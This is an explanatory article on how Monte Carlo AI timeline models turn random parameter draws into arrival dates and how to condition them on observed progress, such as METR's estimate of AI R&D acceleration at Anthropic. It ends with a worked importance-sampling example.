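# Bayesian conditioning of Monte Carlo AI timeline models on observed progress

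## How timeline models turn random parameter draws into arrival dates

A Monte Carlo AI timeline model is a computer simulation that forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of an AI company's research staff. Most of the numbers that go into the forecast are unknown, so the program picks them at random from ranges the modelers think plausible. It repeats the simulation thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. To update that spread by Bayesian conditioning, the forecaster compares each simulated history with what has happened since, and drops or gives less weight to the histories that disagree.

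The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released a model of this kind in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports a median arrival date of 2030 for a "superhuman AI researcher", using parameter estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group. Half of the simulated histories reached this milestone sooner, and the other half reached it later or never. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to about the end of 2028.

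In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released the results of an eleven-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Estimates of the overall acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders also cannot check much of the measurement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

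Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI's own contribution was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. When the group kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because histories that match both figures have slower growth than most of those that reach 1.7 in November. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that people were updating too quickly. Judging who is right requires knowing how such a model produces a date and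 how a measurement should change it.

### From a draw to a date

The simplest timeline model has two unknowns. One is the distance between today's AI and the milestone, and the other is the speed at which AI covers that distance. Forecasters usually measure both in effective compute, which is the computation that goes into training an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains with ten times as much computation, and its algorithms now need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Because the quantities are so large and grow by multiplication, modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Thirtyfold is about 1.5 OOMs. The arrival time is then a plain division:

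years until arrival = OOMs still needed ÷ OOMs gained per year

To turn this into a Monte Carlo model, the forecaster chooses a probability distribution for each unknown. The computer takes one random value from each distribution, simulates year by year until effective compute passes the required level, and records the date. A draw is one set of values together with the history it produces. The dates from thousands of draws form the arrival distribution, and the forecaster reads off its quantiles. The median is the date by which half of the draws have reached the milestone, and the 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth have.

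Five invented draws are enough to see the machinery at work. Suppose that each simulation starts in January 2025:

| Draw | OOMs needed | OOMs per year | Arrival | OOMs gained by January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.0 | mid-2026 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 1.0 | 2029 | 2.0 |
| C | 6 | 1.2 | 2030 | 2.4 |
| D | 6 | 0.6 | 2035 | 1.2 |
| E | 9 | 0.5 | 2043 | 1.0 |

The median arrival date is 2030. The dates cluster on the early side and spread out on the late side, as they do in real models, because dividing by a small growth rate gives a very long wait. Lifland's own December 2025 forecast for full automation of coding had a 10th percentile in 2027, a median in 2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085.

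Running a model once with every parameter at its median doesn't necessarily give the median arrival date, though people often quote the two results side by side. In the table, the median distance is 6 OOMs and the median speed is 1 OOM per year, which gives 2031, a year later than the median arrival date across the draws. In a model with dozens of interacting parameters, the difference can be larger and in either direction.

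Real models also have draws that produce no arrival date. The 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which several later models built on, assigned some probability to the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the algorithms of the time. The random values can also be correlated. The AI Futures Model correlates the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A draw with fast progress in one therefore tends to have fast progress in the other.

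### Where the distributions come from

Some of the distributions are based on data. Researchers can fit a trend to the computation used in past training runs, or to the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, and use the scatter around the trend to set the width of the range. Other parameters describe things that nobody has measured, so modelers guess their values. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its values have an empirical basis and that the rest are based on intuition.

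The Direct Approach model from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, includes such a guess. One of its parameters depends on how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from model-written text. No reliable data existed, so the institute polled its staff and settled on a distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. The 85th percentile is about thirty times the 15th. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI called this perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

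Two members of the AI Futures Project can run the same code and get different dates because they enter different parameter estimates. In December 2025, the median date for full automation of coding was 2029 with Kokotajlo's estimates and late 2030 with Lifland's. The prior is the distribution over draws before anyone has compared them with new evidence. Where data are thin, the prior largely reflects someone's opinion, and new evidence can change it a lot.

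### When AI speeds up its own development

Plain division assumes a constant speed. Most recent models drop that assumption, because AI systems increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems. The speed then depends on how capable AI already is.

At a base rate of 1 OOM per year, a distance of 6 OOMs takes six years to cover without feedback. If AI has no effect on the pace over the first three OOMs, then multiplies it by 1.5 during the fourth, by 2 during the fifth and by 3 during the sixth, the wait becomes 3 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.33, or 4.5 years. All of the reduction comes after the third year. Simulations with feedback can therefore be hard to tell apart for years and then diverge within months.

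Other forces could slow progress. Investment, chip production and energy supply may stop growing at their recent rates, and each further improvement in algorithms may take more research than the last. A serious model simulates these forces together, with a parameter for the strength of each.

### Three models and their milestones

Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, introduced a model written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It simulates how spending on chips and research, together with AI's own labour, raises effective compute. The model was built mainly to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily perform all of them. Epoch AI programmed the model and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes a website that includes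 a Monte Carlo analysis.

GATE (Epoch AI, 2025) simulates a whole economy in which investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch AI built it to let economists, policymakers and AI researchers explore scenarios for growth and automation, and an arrival date is only one of its outputs.

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI automates and accelerates software research at a leading AI company. It forecasts when AI will reach milestones ranging from the automation of coding to superintelligence.

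All these dates depend on how one defines the milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Davidson's milestone is AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. The word "readily" distinguishes what AI could do from what businesses already use it for.

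The AI Futures Project uses several capability milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 model makes this more exact by requiring AI working alone, on 5% of the company's compute, to get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

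The first two milestones concern AI research, and the third concerns ability in all fields. The model authors call the translation from research ability to general ability very rough, and Tadepalli's objection applies most strongly to this step. METR measured the acceleration of AI research, but sceptics of short timelines mostly doubt the later step, in which a superhuman AI researcher must still gather data and experience in other fields. A simulation that makes this step short will turn any evidence for an early SAR into evidence for an early TED-AI, even though METR's measurement contains no information about the link between them.

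### Checking the draws against what happened

People are usually interested in a draw's arrival date, but to reach that date the simulation also generates an amount of computation, an efficiency of algorithms and, in models with feedback, a speed-up from AI for each year along the way. For a model that starts in 2025, part of the simulated period has now passed, so we can compare those simulated values with the real ones.

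Suppose that effective compute actually grew by about 2.2 OOMs between January 2025 and January 2027. Of the invented draws in the table, B and C come close, D and E are much too slow, and A is too fast. Under draw A, the milestone should also have arrived in mid-2026, but it did not. The absence of an event is also evidence, and Epoch AI used it in the Direct Approach model. It adjusted its distribution of required computation because the largest training run to date, at around 10^25 operations, had not produced transformative AI.

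Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. It needs one more quantity, the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if a given draw were the true one. For each draw,

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Draws normally start with equal weights. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the likelihood for that draw and then rescales all of them so that they add up to one. The weighted draws are the posterior, and the new arrival distribution follows from counting the old dates with the new weights. Nobody has to decide separately what the evidence means for 2030 or 2035. Keeping the matching draws and discarding the rest, as Lifland and colleagues did in November, is the special case in which every likelihood is treated as either one or zero.

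Each weight applies to a whole draw, so an observation about one quantity also changes the distributions of the quantities correlated with it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* contains an example that uses a hypothetical outcome in place of an observation. One quantity in that model is how long each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes relative to the previous doubling, once AI has taken over all AI research and if only research taste improves. With Lifland's estimates, the doubling times shrank by 30% or more at each step in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder, which is somewhat stronger than AC, arrived in 2027. This difference came only from selecting the simulations with early coders. They more often had rapidly shrinking doubling times, partly because the same parameters strengthen automation before and after the milestone.

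If an observation is about equally likely under every draw, the weights and the dates stay about the same, however striking the observation is.

### Other ways for a forecast to change

Forecasters often change a date without conditioning. They read new evidence, decide that some parameter should be higher or lower, and rerun the model with the new value. In August 2026, for instance, a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise the median of one parameter, which sets how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3. Such revisions add up, and within about three months of the model's release Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

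A forecaster who revises parameters by hand can use evidence about things the simulation leaves out. But the forecaster weighs that evidence in their head, so critics have no stated likelihood to dispute, and the other parameters don't change unless the forecaster remembers to change them. The forecaster may also count the same evidence twice, by adjusting a parameter in response to a measurement and then conditioning the model on that measurement.

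Rewriting the model is more drastic than conditioning it, because conditioning can only choose among histories that the existing equations can produce, while a rewrite changes the equations. With Lifland's median parameter values, the AI Futures Project's older model, in its version with faster-than-exponential growth of task lengths, reached a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model reached one in December 2031. The project attributed about one of the five years to new parameter estimates, another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the remaining three to changes in the model's structure. The old model had ignored experiments' need for their own computing power. It had also overestimated the effect of early AI assistance, partly because it didn't allow for diminishing returns to research and partly because of a bug. The project wrote that improvements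 to the modelling had shifted its views more than the new empirical evidence had.

So a forecast can move by years without any new facts about the world. Sometimes the right response to a new fact is to doubt the model's equations. After an observation to which their most aggressive forecast had given a probability of less than 4%, Lifland and colleagues filtered the model. They also looked for what was wrong with it, but reached no firm conclusion.

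Finally, a forecaster may publish a personal judgement instead of any of these dates. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, chiefly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which it did not simulate. Kokotajlo added a year to his. The group's November 2026 estimates of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 are likewise personal judgements, informed by the filtered model and several simpler extrapolations.

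## Choosing an observation and stating how likely each draw made it

A forecaster can condition a model only on a quantity that every draw produces, and the error in the observed value must be small enough to tell slow draws from fast ones. Published measurements of AI progress seldom meet both requirements. The models simulate quantities that are hard to measure, so the precise measurements tend to be of other things.

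### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Timeline models directly simulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But AI companies seldom publish this number, so outsiders guess it from signs such as price. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggested it was about five times as large.

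In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high for the company's Claude models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A reply pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, because the figure covers only "most" models. The disclosure therefore doesn't give the compute used in the largest training run, which a forecaster would want to compare with a draw.

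Outsiders can count chips more easily. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. But companies divide that capacity among training, experiments and serving customers, so comparing it with a draw's training compute requires an assumption about the split.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they compare models of similar ability and estimate how much less computation the newer one needed. Estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

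An error in the compute estimate causes an error in the opposite direction in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that an older model took 6 × 10^25 operations, and that outsiders believe a newer model reached the same score with 10^25, a sixfold gain in efficiency. If the newer model really took half as many operations as they believed, the gain was twelvefold. Effective compute is less affected by this error because it's the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who distrusts the split between the two can condition on the product, but the product doesn't show how much of the growth came from algorithms. AI can speed up work on algorithms far more easily than it can build chip factories, so two draws with equal growth in effective compute can have very different futures if one of them owes its growth mostly to algorithms.

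Kaplan also published a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is a useful guide to a model's strength at that point, but it doesn't include any gains from later reinforcement learning.

### Time horizons and capability indices

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

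The professionals lack the background that an employee would have for each task, so they probably take longer than the employee would. Almost all the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting that had affected its published figures, and in May it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

Measurement error is large near that ceiling. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The upper end is 3.6 doublings above the lower end. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is 13 months of progress, so this measurement could hardly distinguish between two draws a year apart in progress.

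METR released a larger set of tasks in November, with a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also warns that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR's old estimate was seven months. The new rate implies that horizons grow 10 times a year, up from about 3.3 times. Part of this increase came with an earlier revision, described in *METR Time Horizons*, in which METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. A forecaster should therefore not compare a horizon from one set of tasks with a trend from another.

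The new tests also included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful. This matters when the horizon is used in a timeline model to represent progress towards automating research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

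Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score rather than relying on one set of tasks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian version of the method, which gives better-justified error estimates, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Combining benchmarks doesn't correct flaws in them, however. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI reviewed the quality of several benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge another four.

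The ECI has no natural unit, and no timeline model requires a draw to reach a particular score, such as 174, so the index's slope is more useful than its level. A steady rise in the index goes with exponential growth in time horizons, so points per year behave like OOMs per year multiplied by an unknown constant. Dividing this year's slope by an earlier one removes the constant. METR used such a ratio when it examined Anthropic.

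### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

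The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team placed each model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. This matters because a model can speed up research inside the company well before the public hears of it.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

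When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

The estimate also depends on which AI models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models, and that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. METR thought the newer models made a lasting change more plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) tried combining a jump at Mythos with a steeper slope afterwards, and got a ratio of 1.63, or 1.69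 when allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research.

Most of the team weighed all the evidence to reach the headline figure of about twice the earlier pace, and said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and their guess of 80% for AI's share applies only to October 2026.

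Outsiders can do little to test that guess because of Anthropic's redactions. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic gave commercial reasons for the redactions. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

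The break in the trend may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited AI assistance for that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, so the same change in training may have reached Anthropic later. This is a serious objection to the 80%, because it also explains why the faster pace has lasted. METR may have evidence against it among the redacted material, but a forecaster who can't see that evidence should give this explanation some probability.

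### From twice the pace to an AI-attributable figure

METR's ratio includes every cause of faster progress, so the forecaster has to remove the non-AI ones before comparing it with a draw. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the excess over the old pace is 0.9. Taking 80% of the excess gives

AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in November. The calculation multiplies a measured slope by a subjective share, and the result is sensitive to both:

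| AECI growth ratio | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.9 |

The two inputs also refer to different times. The ratio of 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% applies to October 2026. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about 2. If so, the average understates the current acceleration, and comparing it with a draw's value for a single month would be misleading. Averaging the draw's values over the same year avoids this mismatch.

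### Uplift and revenue

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, and people easily confuse it with the acceleration of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much the two can differ. She supposes that better software doubles the overall rate of progress. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so the extra progress must come from algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

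Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the simple formula that Cotra adopts, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so doubling output with the same compute takes four times the labour. Squaring her range of 2 to 3 gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A forecaster who entered 1.7 as a model's labour uplift would badly understate what METR found.

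Direct measurements of uplift give conflicting results. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Cotra notes that this is close to her figure of 10, but the match is weak support because her assumptions could have produced a much lower or higher number. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

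Experiments can instead underestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in its productivity study were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought its estimate was probably a lower bound.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming standard economics and code as good and as concise as before, he inferred that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. One of these uplift figures measures code, another a researcher's whole output and a third how fast people feel they are working, so each corresponds to a different variable in a model.

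A company can measure its revenue almost exactly, but revenue depends on prices, competition and customers' habits as well as on what the AI can do. The AI Futures Project has considered using both revenue and coding uplift to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation needs. To condition on revenue, the forecaster must first assume how it relates to the AI's ability, and nearly all of the error comes from that assumption.

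### Milestones that have not arrived

Even without a benchmark, the fact that a milestone has not been reached can be evidence against a draw. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Draws that had reached the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone by then therefore have a likelihood close to zero.

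This evidence is reliable but often weak. If 4% of the draws put arrival before today, removing them moves the median only to the old 52nd percentile.

Milestones closer to present ability are harder to condition on, because people who look at the same facts disagree about whether AI has reached them. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. A company may also reach a milestone without announcing it. For a draw that places the milestone just before the present, a likelihood such as 0.1 or 0.2 is therefore safer than zero.

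### Writing the likelihood

The likelihood compares the published measurement with the measurement that a draw predicts. It's usually best to translate the draw into the evaluator's terms rather than adjust the published number. For METR's ratio, this means adding the contribution of other factors, which is 20% of 0.9, or 0.18, on METR's figures, to the AI-attributable acceleration in the draw. A draw in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 therefore predicts a ratio of 1.88.

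For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as compute, time horizons and growth ratios, an error of a given factor is about as likely upwards as downwards. A log-normal error suits them. If y is the measurement and m is the draw's prediction, then

likelihood ∝ exp(−(ln y − ln m)² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error on the logarithmic scale. For ECI points, or for quantities already in OOMs, the same formula works without the logarithms and becomes an ordinary normal error. Any constant in front cancels when the forecaster rescales the weights, provided that σ is the same for every draw.

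A first value for σ comes from dividing the width of a published 95% interval by 3.92, the number of standard deviations it spans. For METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, this gives (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) ÷ 3.92, or 0.16, which covers only the errors in the scores. If the forecaster also treats the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from different analyses as roughly a 95% range, that range gives a second error of 0.25. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the total is √(0.16² + 0.25²), or 0.30. METR's remark that neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising is consistent with a σ of 0.30, since those two values imply 0.21 if read as a 95% range and 0.33 if read as an 80% range.

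The next table shows how the width of the error changes the likelihoods of four draws, each relative to the draw at 1.7. The last column uses the narrow error of 0.16 again but includes a 25% probability that nostalgebraist's explanation is right, assuming that in that case other factors contributed 0.72 and AI only 0.18.

| AI-attributable acceleration in the draw | σ = 0.16 | σ = 0.30 | σ = 0.16, with 25% on the rival explanation |
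|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

METR's measurement counts about twenty to one against the draw at 1.1 with the narrow error, but less than two and a half to one with the wider error. Much of the apparent strength of this evidence comes from treating the published interval as the whole error.

The rival explanation also restores much of the slow draws' weight, but it doesn't restore any of the fast one's. A larger σ can't reproduce this, because it reduces the penalty for misses in both directions. When there is a specific alternative cause, it's better to include it explicitly and argue about its probability.

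σ does not yet account for the gap between the metric and the model. AECI covers well-specified tasks, while the simulation concerns research as a whole, and Anthropic may differ from the leading company that the model describes. No data are available to estimate the size of this extra error, so the forecaster must choose it. An extra error of 0.2 would raise σ from 0.30 to 0.36. The forecaster should publish the chosen value and show the results for a smaller and a larger one.

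Some measurements need an asymmetric likelihood. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 1.2 doublings above the bottom of its interval and 2.5 below the top, so the likelihood should fall off more slowly above 12 hours than below. If a test can't measure above 16 hours and an AI system exceeds that, the likelihood is the probability that a system as capable as the one in the draw would exceed it too. Draws with horizons of 30 and 300 hours then get nearly the same weight, because the test can't distinguish them.

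### Counting the same evidence twice

The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Conditioning the model on those same horizons uses them twice. Suppose a parameter's prior comes entirely from a trend and has a standard deviation of 0.2. Applying the trend data again as a likelihood shrinks this to 0.14, so the forecast looks 30% more certain without any new evidence. Modelers can prevent this by recording the date of the last measurement behind each prior and conditioning only on later measurements.

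Overlap between metrics is harder to spot. *Epoch AI*, an unofficial page of notes, describes how Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for AECI and added its own benchmarks. Most of the roughly 300 models in AECI come from Epoch's public data. AECI and Epoch's own scale are not directly comparable, but a fault in the shared data would affect both. If two measurements have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth 2 ÷ (1 + ρ) independent measurements. At a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.1, but multiplying their likelihoods as if they were independent would count them as 2.

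The same caution applies to repeated announcements. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in Anthropic's private August risk report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5 in September, and METR's November analysis gave 1.9. All three figures depend on one company's internal data, and probably on many of the same models, so they are not independent confirmations. A forecaster should choose the best-documented figure and use the others only to judge its error.

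### A checklist for accepting an observation

- Name the variable in the simulation that the observation measures. If there isn't one, write down the equation that connects them and give it an error of its own.
- Match the period. Compare a yearly average with a yearly average, and use one set of tasks throughout.
- Find out what the published interval leaves out, especially the choice of models and the method of analysis.
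- Ask what else could have produced the number, and give each serious alternative a probability.
- Check whether the data, or anything built from them, already went into the prior or into another observation.
- Note how much of the evidence outsiders can inspect.
- Fix the likelihood before looking at what it does to the arrival dates.

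## Rejecting or reweighting the draws, with a worked example

Once a forecaster has chosen an observation and written down its likelihood, conditioning the model takes only a few lines of code. The forecaster can keep every draw and give more weight to those that fit the observation better, or discard the draws that miss it by more than a set amount. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the two procedures work and why their answers differ.

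### A model with nine possible histories

The toy model has two unknowns. D, the number of OOMs still needed at the start, is 4, 8 or 16, each with probability 1/3. g, the growth in OOMs per year, is 0.5, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. D and g are independent. Growth stays constant over time, so the milestone arrives D/g years after the start.

The nine combinations give only five arrival times, from 2 years (D = 4, g = 2) to 32 years (D = 16, g = 0.5). At the slowest growth rate, only the shortest distance takes 8 years or less. At the middle rate two of the three distances do, and at the fastest rate all three do. The prior chance of arrival within 8 years is therefore

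1/4 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.667

Two years after the start, researchers measure 3 OOMs of growth, with a standard error of 1 OOM. Draws with g = 0.5 predict 1 OOM by then, those with g = 1 predict 2, and those with g = 2 predict 4, so none matches the measurement exactly.

### Reweighting

Statisticians call this procedure importance sampling. It has five steps:

1. Draw every parameter from its prior and run the simulation. Save the arrival date and the simulated value of the quantity that researchers measured.
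2. Calculate the likelihood for each draw and use it as the draw's raw weight, w.
3. Divide each raw weight by the sum of all the raw weights, Σw. The results are the normalised weights, which add up to one.
4. To find the probability of an event, such as arrival within 8 years, add up the normalised weights of the draws in which it happens.
5. To find a quantile, sort the draws by arrival date, put those that never arrive at the end, and add up the normalised weights from the earliest onwards. The weighted median is the date at which the running total reaches 0.5, and the weighted 90th percentile is the date at which it reaches 0.9.

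When several measurements have independent errors, a draw's raw weight is the product of their likelihoods. A computer may round a product of many small numbers to zero, so it's safer to add the logarithms of the likelihoods for each draw, then subtract the largest total from every draw's total before exponentiating.

For the toy model, a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 OOM gives these results:

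| g | Prior | Growth predicted over two years | Miss | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.303 | 0.621 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.152 | 0.310 |

The middle and fast rates miss by the same amount in opposite directions, so they get the same likelihood, exp(−1/2). The slow rate misses by twice as much and gets exp(−2). The sixth column adds up to 0.489, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior. The chance of arrival within 8 years rises to

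0.069 × 1/3 + 0.621 × 2/3 + 0.310 × 1 = 0.747

Each of the three values of D keeps its probability of one third, because growth over the first two years contains no information about the distance. Updating the probabilities for D would require a different kind of observation.

The median arrival time is 8 years both before and after the update. After the update, the cumulative probability of arrival is 0.414 at 4 years and 0.747 at 8 years, and the toy model has no dates in between. A real model has thousands of different dates, so its median moves more smoothly. Even in a real model, the probability of arrival by a fixed date can reveal a change that isn't visible in a single quantile.

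### How many draws the weights are worth

An estimate from unequal weights is noisier than one from the same number of equal weights, because it depends mostly on the heavily weighted draws. Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one draw has all the weight, to N, when all N draws have the same weight. In the toy model it is 85% of N, so 10,000 weighted draws give about as much precision as 8,500 equally weighted ones.

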